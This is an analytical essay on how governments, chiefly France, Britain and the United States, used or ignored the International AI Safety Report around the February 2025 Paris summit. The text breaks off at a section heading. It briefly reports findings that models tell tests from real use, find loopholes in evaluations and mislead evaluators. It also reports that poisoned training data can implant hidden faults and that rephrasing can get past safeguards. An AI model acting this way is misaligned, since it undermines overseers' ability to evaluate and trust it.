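# How governments received the International AI Safety Report after the 2025 Paris summit

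## What the report is and what it means for a government to use it

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well developers and governments can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition on 29 January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

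Governments asked for the report at a summit on AI safety. Days after the first full edition came out, the Paris summit shifted attention to investment and adoption. What governments have done with the report since then depends partly on what they originally agreed to, which was less than the phrase "backed by 30 countries" suggests.

### Who asked for it and who runs it

The request for the report came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union as agreeing to support the work. It also set two limits that still hold. The report would summarise existing research without producing new research, and it would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.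 In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak told the delegates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea and that every country had committed to nominate experts.

Britain has supported the project ever since. It commissioned Bengio, and the Crown owns the copyright. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) hosts the secretariat, which includes a few staff from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. The UK government committed in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

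The Chair has the final say on the report's scope, choice of writers and wording, under rules from February 2024 set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). About 96 experts contributed to the first full edition and more than 100 to the second. The UK government claims that neither industry nor any government influenced the content, which is true only if influence means a veto. Serving officials comment on drafts, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the outside reviewers of the first edition. The secretariat, largely British civil servants, collates the comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

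### What a seat on the panel commits a government to

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each nominates one person. Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice while a report is in preparation and comments on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat try to get the members to agree. If that fails, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules do not provide for a vote or for approval by governments.

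Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only member to record objections in that appendix of the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). He found the tone excessively negative and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. He also called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission. The report notes no objections from the other 31 members, but this does not show that 29 governments, the EU and the UN agreed with it. Some nominees were serving officials, like Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Others held no government post. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, whose comments on a draft reveal very little about the views of the Japanese cabinet.

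Two of the panel's 30 nations, Australia and the Philippines, were marked "awaiting nomination" in the July 2025 membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. According to the same page, members' only duty in their own countries is to share and promote the findings, and this duty applies to the nominee rather than to any ministry.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), states that it does not represent the views of the Chair or of any individual contributor, "nor any of the governments that have supported its development". By November 2025, a short supplement to that edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), had softened this slightly to "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 edition keeps "necessarily". However, an earlier supplement, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio,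 Clare and colleagues, 2025), strengthened the disclaimer by adding that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy or regulatory approach.

Press releases describe government support more loosely. In May 2024 the UK government called the interim report "supported by over 30 nations". PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), dated 25 November 2025, describes the report itself as backed by "over 30 countries and international organisations". Ten weeks later the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) wrote more carefully that the panel backs the report and that the countries nominate the panel's members. The panel list in the 2026 edition, where the United States no longer appears, names 29 countries plus the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation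 and Development (OECD). The total is 32, so "over 30" is correct only because it counts countries and international organisations together.

So a government's backing for the report means only that it has a nominee on the panel. Each edition so far opens with forewords from a British minister and a minister of the country about to host the next summit (South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026). These forewords are government statements, but they come only from the commissioning state and the summit hosts, and they praise the exercise without adopting its findings.

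### What the two editions found

The first full edition runs to nearly 300 pages, and most officials will have encountered it through its two-page list of key findings or its executive summary. By 18 February 2025, after the Paris summit had ended, the summary was available on the British government's website in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish as well as English. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the executive summary to three pages and ended the risk sections with notes on evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers.

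The table compares the two executive summaries on misuse, loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it) and safeguards.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | In tests, a model sometimes beat experts with internet access at planning how to produce biological weapons. One company raised its own rating of the risk from "low" to "medium". | Several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. |
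| Cyberattacks | Systems could do tasks of low and medium complexity. State-sponsored actors were exploring them. | In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations. |
| Loss of control | Systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Researchers saw modest advances towards them. | Systems still lacked them. Models more often told tests from real use and found loopholes in evaluations. |
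| Safeguards | No combination of techniques fully resolved even the well-established harms. | Attacks on safeguards had become harder, but rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps could still work. Risk management remained largely voluntary. |

Most of the changes from the left column to the right reflect a shift from laboratory findings to evidence from real-world use, most clearly in the cyber row. In the biological row, "could not rule out" describes the limits of the developers' tests, and Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to judge how far material obstacles still hold back someone who wants a biological weapon. A minister who cites the report as evidence that AI systems are helping terrorists build pathogens is overstating its findings. The headline judgement on loss of control did not change, but it rests on evidence published before December 2025 and does not cover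 later events.

### What the experts agree on and what they dispute

Much of what the experts agree on in the report is that nobody yet knows the answers to certain questions, so calling it a consensus document, as people often do, can mislead.

The report's editions treat some harms as settled: scams, non-consensual sexual imagery, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy. The first full edition notes a broad consensus that general-purpose AI at the time could not cause a loss of control. It also claims broad consensus on a list of unanswered questions where progress would help, including how fast capabilities will advance, what thresholds should trigger precautions, and how the models work inside.

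Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is within several years. Some call it implausible, some call it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the outcome would be so bad. Bengio reports a similar split over the wider group of emerging risks, which includes AI-enabled biological attacks and large-scale job losses. Some experts think the danger is decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within a few years. Experts also disagree about whether making models bigger will overcome their remaining weaknesses, and economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs. As of the second edition, it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyber security.

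*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from June 2025, quotes the report's passage on loss of control in full, including its account of the disagreement among experts. An official who cites the report as showing that experts agree AI will soon escape control, or that they dismiss the idea, is misquoting it.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the report's first full edition, objects that the chapter on reducing risk deals mainly with technical methods, and that making an AI system reliable is not the same as making its use safe. Seoighe made a related complaint about human-rights assessments. Bengio himself had acknowledged a similar limit in the report, writing that his team looked mainly at technical aspects of progress and did not discuss how different approaches to regulation might affect its speed. The report therefore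 seems to carry more authority on the capabilities of models than on how institutions should respond to them.

### The evidence dilemma, the Key Updates and a narrower scope

The report describes, but does not resolve, the problem governments face in deciding when to act while so much is in dispute. It calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities sometimes advance suddenly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Early precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that bad ones can become entrenched. Waiting for firm evidence may leave a society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. Bengio mentions two ways in which companies and governments try to ease the dilemma. They can agree in advance that certain evidence of risk will trigger certain precautions, or require developers to show evidence of safety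 before releasing a model.

Because the report makes no recommendations, governments can accurately quote the dilemma in support of opposite policies. One can cite the danger of waiting to justify legislating early, while another can hold back because of the danger of useless rules.

The first edition was partly out of date by the time it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above any earlier model's in programming and in abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. A yearly report was too slow to keep up with such changes, so two shorter supplements, called Key Updates, followed in the autumn of 2025.

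The first, published on 15 October, covered capabilities and risks. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models now correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The length of software and reasoning tasks that leading systems could finish half the time had risen in a year from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long a human would need. In a few laboratory studies, researchers had caught models recognising that they were being tested and misleading their evaluators.

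The second update, published on 25 November, covered safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past a model's defences about half the time, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in training data could implant a hidden fault. Models whose weights anyone can download trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number a year earlier, but it was uncertain how well those frameworks worked in practice.

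The second full edition narrowed the report's scope. It concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impact, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and adds sections on human autonomy and society's resilience. Bengio and colleagues explain that a careful synthesis is most valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI, can take the broader questions. A ministry that writes about copyright in 2026 without mentioning the report is therefore not ignoring relevant findings, because the current edition does not cover copyright.

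### How to tell whether a government used it

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy research, lists seven meanings of "using" research. The literature that grew out of her work usually distinguishes three. Instrumental use means that a finding changes a decision officials have to make. Conceptual use means that research alters how officials see a problem, often over years and often without their remembering where the idea came from. Symbolic use means citing research to support a position already taken, or to show that one is paying attention. Conceptual use leaves the fewest written traces, but Weiss thought it was probably the most common.

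A second body of work concerns what makes governments listen. David Cash and colleagues, in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), studied efforts to connect science with decisions. They concluded that information is more likely to influence action when the people concerned find it salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (scientifically sound) and legitimate (produced by people who were fair to differing interests and views). They also found that strengthening one of the three usually weakens the others. The report faces this trade-off. Bengio's final say over the wording protects its credibility, but governments with no control over the text have little reason to treat it as their own. The report gains legitimacy from the nominees from some thirty countries, but not from having a secretariat run by one government. Narrowing the scope probably made the report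 more relevant to officials who deal with frontier models and less relevant to everyone else.

A government document alone is not enough to apply either scheme, so the cases below are sorted by what each document shows. The five grades are used only for this sorting and do not come from a published scheme.

- Ceremonial mention: the government welcomes, lists or describes the report, and no decision refers to anything in it.
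- Citation for a finding: the government names the report as the source of a specific claim and uses that claim in an argument, a rule or a plan.
- Matching action without citation: the government acts on a risk in the way a finding would suggest but does not name the report.
- Omission: the government deals with a subject the report covers, at a date when it could have cited it, and does not, and does not act on the finding either.
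- Contradiction: the government denies a finding, or argues against the approach of assessing and preventing harm in advance.

The grades apply to documents and acts, so one government can receive several. They are not ranked, since an official who argues against a finding may have read the report more closely than one who praises it in a speech. Light regulation alone never counts as contradiction, because the report makes no recommendations and a government can accept every finding and still decide to do nothing.

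The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* is easy to classify as a ceremonial mention because no decision depends on it. The page introduces the edition, names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and lists the Australian organisations that contributed.

Counting the policy documents that cite the report would be a useful start. The Chair's office gives the numbers of experts and of countries and organisations in its press releases of November 2025 and February 2026, but no count of citations in policy documents. Even a good count would give a polite mention in a preamble the same weight as a finding that changed a rule.

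The third grade of use is hard to establish. Suppose a parliament passes a law in late 2025 that requires developers of the largest models to test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. The law does not mention the report. The report may have had no influence on it, even though both editions discuss this risk at length. The report contains no original research, and everything in it about biological weapons had an earlier source that the drafters could have read directly, including test results published by developers. Governments were also worried about misuse before the report existed, and they listed it among the risks of frontier AI in the declaration they issued at Bletchley in 2023.

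Further evidence could change that judgement. The first thing to check is the date of the earliest draft, because a clause written before January 2025 cannot come from the first full edition, though it might come from the interim report. Committee hearings, explanatory notes and the drafters' own accounts could also show a link, as could evidence that any of the report's writers advised the drafters. A distinctive phrase such as "evidence dilemma" in an explanatory note would be a strong hint, but "biosecurity risk" is too common to suggest a link. Without such evidence, the law remains classed as matching action without citation, however close the match.

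## The Paris summit of February 2025

Before the summit opened, Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, praised the report in a joint foreword to its first full edition. They called the report a foundation for discussions at the AI Action Summit, which France was to host with India in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety" and that "safety brings trust!"

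On the day of publication, Chappaz said in a UK government press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, that the findings would inform "crucial discussions" in Paris and that the work should continue for the long term. Bengio had announced after the Seoul summit, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that the final version would be presented in Paris. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed the finished report among the deliverables it expected there.

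The French and British statements are ceremonial mentions in the grading used here, but they are unusually specific because the ministers named the meeting that the findings were supposed to influence.

### Where Bengio presented the report

The UK government later wrote on its page for the report that the presentation took place at the AI Action Summit. Whether that is right depends on what counts as the summit. The official part consisted of a forum on 10 February and a plenary session of heads of state and government the next day, both at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall. *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts some 100 side events over about ten days. The French government organised some of them and was not involved in others.

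Three of Bengio's appearances are documented, all outside the forum and the plenary. By 7 February he had presented the report at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, according to a news story that ran in both Hürriyet Daily News and Free Malaysia Today under the title *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

He then discussed it at a Tony Blair Institute forum, on a panel with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who is now an academic at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025) calls the forum a side event and dates her remarks to 10 February, while the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* says the panel took place before the summit opened that Monday.

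The last of the three took place on the summit's second day, at a conference on AI evaluation organised by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique with Microsoft and other partners. The programme lists Bengio from 5.45 to 5.55 pm, between former French prime minister Bernard Cazeneuve and a panel discussion (Renaissance Numérique, 2025).

People who were in Paris gave harsher accounts. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". He added that participating organisations had hastily arranged talks on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also says the report was "quite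 literally pushed into a back room", at a side event, while executives took the main stage.

The two accounts are so close in wording that they may not be independent, and neither gives the room, the time or the audience. The outline programme in the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) doesn't mention the report, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the programme describes each day in only a sentence or two and the ministry first posted it on 22 January, a week before the report came out. The documents establish that Bengio presented the report at side events. Only two critics say this happened in a back room, and who attended is unknown.

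Several advisers to the report attended the summit. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by the New Zealand computer scientist Alistair Knott, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the attendees, all of them senior advisers to the report. It also lists Amandeep Singh Gill and Jerry Sheehan, who represented the UN and the OECD on the report's Expert Advisory Panel.

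Another senior adviser, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, spoke at the dinner that President Emmanuel Macron gave at the Élysée Palace on 10 February, with US Vice President JD Vance among the guests. The dinner gave her more direct access to the leaders than any session on the report offered. *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), the text of her speech, published afterwards, describes the trade-off between safety and progress as "a false choice". Chappaz and Kyle had made roughly the same point in their foreword, though Nelson did not name the report.

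### What the main stage dealt with

France invited far more people than Britain had in 2023. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, compared with 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley. Besides Macron and Vance, the politicians there included Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Knott thought the summit was really two events, a meeting of leaders and "a rather cheesy media event in a huge exhibition centre".

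The main announcements were about investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. On the second day, von der Leyen announced €200 billion for Europe. According to CSIS, more than 60 European companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission's own initiative, InvestAI, contributed the other €50 billion, though Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the full €200 billion an investment fund.

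The summit's main project for the public good was Current AI, a partnership to build open AI models and share datasets. It started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies, according to *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. This sum is less than half of one per cent of the French investment figure.

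The speeches matched the announcements. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said, "The biggest risk could be missing out" (Axios, 2025, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*). Macron promoted French nuclear electricity for data centres with the line "Plug, baby, plug". OpenAI executives, whose company had its own interest in data centres, told Axios that in private meetings, too, government leaders cared more about building data centres than about safety. Project teams pitched their AI applications from the central stage of the Grand Palais on the morning of 10 February, according to a French government programme.

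Vance told the leaders the next day that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Some speakers did raise harms. Christy Hoffman, head of the union federation UNI Global Union, prepared remarks warning that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years. Africanews' *Paris AI summit* (2025) describes discussion of software to combat hate speech and child sexual abuse, and an appeal from Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, to put safe AI first. These harms, which people could already observe or expect soon, overlap with the report's list of established harms and its chapter on jobs, but not with its passages on biological weapons or loss of control, the risks the Bletchley summit had become known for.

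### The leaders' statement, paragraph by paragraph

The summit's formal result was the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It has six paragraphs and, by the columnist Parmy Olson's count, 799 words. The Prime Minister of Canada published the full text with a list of its signatories.

In the first paragraph, the signatories base their work on three principles, "science, solutions" and policy standards. In the second, they ask for AI that is, among other things, "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and for help to countries that lack AI capacity. The third begins with a list of international work that they acknowledge: UN resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, the African Union's strategy, and the efforts of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The list omits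 the International AI Safety Report, although this was the obvious place to mention it. The rest of the paragraph sets six priorities, from access and open AI to jobs, sustainability and international governance. Three actions follow: a platform for public-interest AI, work on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs.

In the fourth paragraph, on governance, the signatories reaffirm a commitment to start an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI under the UN. They endorsed this planned body but not the International AI Safety Report, which had been published twelve days before the summit.

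The fifth paragraph covers safety in three sentences. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in advancing cooperation on AI safety, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The sixth paragraph is about future AI meetings, including a summit in Kigali.

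The summit's statement does not name the report, as Knott noted at the time. It also does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The word "safety" appears in several of its paragraphs, so Caroli overstates when she writes for CSIS that the concept of safety seems to have disappeared from the summit's official documents. But the only danger the statement describes is false or manipulated information.

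The table compares the Paris text with the outcomes of the two earlier summits, at Bletchley and Seoul. Its entries for those summits come mainly from later accounts by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer and CSIS, so it compares what the meetings produced rather than the exact wording of their declarations.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the main text | 29 | 11, including the EU | 60, including the EU and the African Union Commission |
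| The report | The countries present agreed to support its creation, in a separate chair's statement | Bengio's team delivered the interim version | Not named |
| Severe risks | Governments recognised help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems | Companies agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk | None named |
| Commitments | Some companies agreed to let governments test models early | Companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before Paris | Leaders "note" the earlier commitments and launch work on public-interest AI, energy and jobs |

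Counts of the Paris signatories differ slightly. CSIS gives 61, while the Canadian list has 58 states and two organisations. Of the 30 countries with a seat on the report's Expert Advisory Panel, 24 are on the Canadian list, including China, France, India and Japan. They signed even though the statement does not mention the report and this was the first summit after its publication. Britain and the United States are not on the list, for largely different reasons. The other four panel countries missing from it are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, though a missing name does not prove a refusal.

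The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* comes closer than the leaders' statement to mentioning the report. It says that Bletchley had "sparked an effort" towards a "solid scientific consensus" on AI, which almost certainly refers to the report but does not name it. The Élysée also issued separate texts on public-interest AI, which the Sorbonne's AI centre links to in SCAI's *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, so the omission is certain only for the leaders' statement and the press kit. techUK, by contrast, listed the report first among the summit's four main outcomes, although it had appeared in January, before the summit.

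The summit statement omits the severe risks described in the report, but its signatories took up four other subjects covered in the first full edition: labour markets, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Their network of job observatories is a sensible response to the report's finding that economists disagree about AI's effect on employment. However, they did not cite the report when they created the network, and there is no sign that it influenced their decision. A working group had been preparing the summit's output on jobs since the summer of 2024, before the full edition was published.

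In February 2025 the report still covered most of the summit's topics. This overlap also weakens the easiest excuse for leaving it out, which is that the summit had moved on to topics the report did not cover.

### Why the organisers widened the agenda

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, ran the preparations. She had set out her views well before the report appeared, as co-chair of a French government commission on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, observed in July 2024 that the commission had largely dismissed the risks of the most advanced models as hype. The commission suspected that talk of such risks was used to justify barriers that would protect the dominant companies, most of them American. France had meanwhile signed the international declarations on those same risks. French officials had thus chosen the summit's agenda before any of them could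 read the report's first full edition, so the agenda does not show what they thought of its findings.

In the press kit, the organisers set out a positive case in three parts. First, they wrote, only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, and 119 took part in none. Second, a few private companies controlled the technology, which threatened countries' independence and left useful projects, such as work on cancer, short of data. Third, people wanted a say. More than 700 participants had worked in five groups, on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance.

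The organisers had a good argument for wider participation. Eleven signatories is a thin basis for governing a technology that everyone uses, and a country with few computers and no AI company has reasons to care more about access to AI than about what a frontier model might do in a laboratory. But the organisers could have widened the agenda and still mentioned the report. Their own scheme put science first among three public goods, ahead of solutions and standards. They seem to have treated the science as work already completed at the Bletchley summit.

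They also thought fears about AI had gone too far. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," Bouverot said before the summit, in a report carried by The News International, a Pakistani newspaper. "We should not be afraid of innovation," Macron told French regional papers, quoted in Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025).

Bouverot's remarks from the stage are less clear than her critics suggest. Transformer reported that she dismissed existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival, as "science fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls the opening address the same way. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted her opening words, reprinted in China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), as saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world of application". She had used nearly the same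 phrase in her introduction to the press kit, there referring to making AI less mysterious to the public.

Neither passage mentions existential risk, but a listener who had just seen the banners in the main hall could have taken the remark as a reference to it. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the banners promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They also quote the phrase "exaggerated anxieties" as the summit's view of AI risk, without naming anyone who used it.

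Bouverot had been more direct in an interview before the summit, when she said there was then no evidence that an AI system could escape human control. This fits the report's finding of broad agreement that the systems of early 2025 could not cause a loss of control. But it leaves out the rest of the finding, that experts disagree widely about the next several years. The omission was convenient for a summit host, because the full finding would have been awkward to place beside those banners.

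### What the critics said, and the complaint about length

Criticism of the statement began the week before the summit, when Transformer published a leaked draft and Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer reported that the final version was identical. If so, nothing that Bengio or anyone else said in Paris changed the text, and the report would have had to be worked into it during the preparations, when only the interim version existed. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites *The Times* as reporting that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environment and the UN. The signed text includes the environment and the UN, so American pressure can at most partly explain the statement's omissions.

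Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks on a timescale that leaders needed to take much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that the signatories had ignored a "scientific and political consensus" about smarter-than-human AI from Bletchley. His claim of a political consensus is fair, given what governments signed in 2023, but his claim of a scientific one goes further than the International AI Safety Report, which describes a dispute among experts on that question.

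Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity, though he did not mention the report in the remarks Axios printed. He wanted the next summit to address AI's risks, the economic upheaval to come and how to keep democracies in the lead. The last of these is closer to Vance's concerns than to Bengio's.

The complaint most relevant to the report came from a workshop of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Knott noted that speakers there called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and said it should have given the report more attention and had companies present their safety procedures for others to criticise. In *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, Knott concluded that the report should have informed the discussion in Paris but did not.

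The organisers' press kit had promised an opportunity "to take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by leading developers. According to CSIS, many of the companies that signed up in Seoul did produce their frameworks, but none presented one at the summit. Campos and Touzet say that the summit programme excluded this follow-up. The criticism about companies is easier to check than the one about tone, and it is stronger than the one about the back room because critics can hold the organisers to their own plan.

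The summit's organisers made room for technical work on a risk that the report covers at length, though not in front of the heads of state. The programme for 11 February included a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cyber security experts were to work through crises involving AI systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore overstates the case when he writes that discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised".

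Another objection, unrelated to politics, was that the report was too long. AI for Good, a platform of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, wrote in a digest that the report "is long" and that Fu Ying had suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In the BBC's milder account, Fu thanked Bengio, who was sitting on the same panel, for a "very, very long" document, said that the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages, and admitted that she had not finished it.

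The joke explains little about what happened in Paris, though it's true that few ministers will read 300 pages in the twelve days between publication and a summit. The English edition had a two-page list of key findings near the front, and naming a report in a list of existing initiatives takes only one line and doesn't require reading it.

The same digest describes the report as out of step with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". Bengio's team had proposed no rules, and much of the report covers technical tools for managing risk. If people at the summit shared the digest's impression, some of them were setting aside a report they had mistaken for a call to regulate. Bengio may have contributed to the confusion. Free Malaysia Today reported that, while presenting the report at the École normale supérieure, he said his greatest fear was that humanity could disappear within ten years.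 This was a personal fear and not a finding of the report, but listeners who had not read the report could not have known that.

In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu wrote that the International AI Safety Report had received much attention in China, and she quoted from its passage on the choices that societies and governments face.

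## The US federal government from January 2025 to June 2026

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report lists Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American member of its Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues finished writing it on 5 December 2024, while Joe Biden was president, and it came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump took office. The American backing for it therefore came from Biden's administration, and Khan's listing doesn't show what Trump's officials thought of the findings.

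Trump issued two executive orders on AI before the first full edition of the report came out, so neither can have been a response to it. On his first day in office he rescinded Biden's executive order of October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which, according to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On 23 January he signed a replacement that called for American dominance in AI and ordered officials to write the plan. Officials could have read the interim version of May 2024, but nothing in the plan's account of the two orders suggests that it influenced either one.

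### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance addressed the Paris summit on 11 February, thirteen days after the report came out. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, admired the speech and called it a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) also treats regulation as his main target.

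The report takes no position on regulation, so Vance could have accepted all of its findings and still given most of this speech. Two passages go beyond opposing regulation. In one, he refers to "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase recalled in the Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Here he argues against the whole approach of assessing harm in advance, which counts as contradiction in the grading used here.

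In the other passage, which is about work, the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reprints Vance's claim that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who fear for workers' jobs "miss the point". The International AI Safety Report had found economists divided on the question. Vance may have meant only that people will always be needed, which is compatible with many of them losing their jobs. But as an answer to fears about jobs, his claim sounds like a forecast much more confident than the evidence allows.

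His own administration hedged five months later. In the Action Plan, the White House repeated that AI would complement workers and not replace them, but it also asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics and other agencies to study displacement and wages. A new research hub at the Department of Labor was to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". These measures are roughly consistent with a belief that economists were divided.

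### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute, the government's office for testing advanced models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

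CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and its work changed less than its name. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Brookings noted in March 2026 that CAISI still convened the international network of safety institutes.

Lutnick said that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He said it would also look for foreign influence exerted through adversaries' AI systems. Both editions of the report have sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Lutnick's list omits loss of control, although "such as" allows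 for other risks.

The word "demonstrable" suits some of these risks better than others. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report had evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, but for biological weapons it had only tests that could not rule out the danger. If CAISI worked only on risks already demonstrated, it would struggle to justify its work on biology. Lutnick sensibly included biology anyway, but he too was then acting before the evidence was firm, which is one side of the evidence dilemma, even though his wording suggested that he had avoided it.

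### The Action Plan against the report's findings

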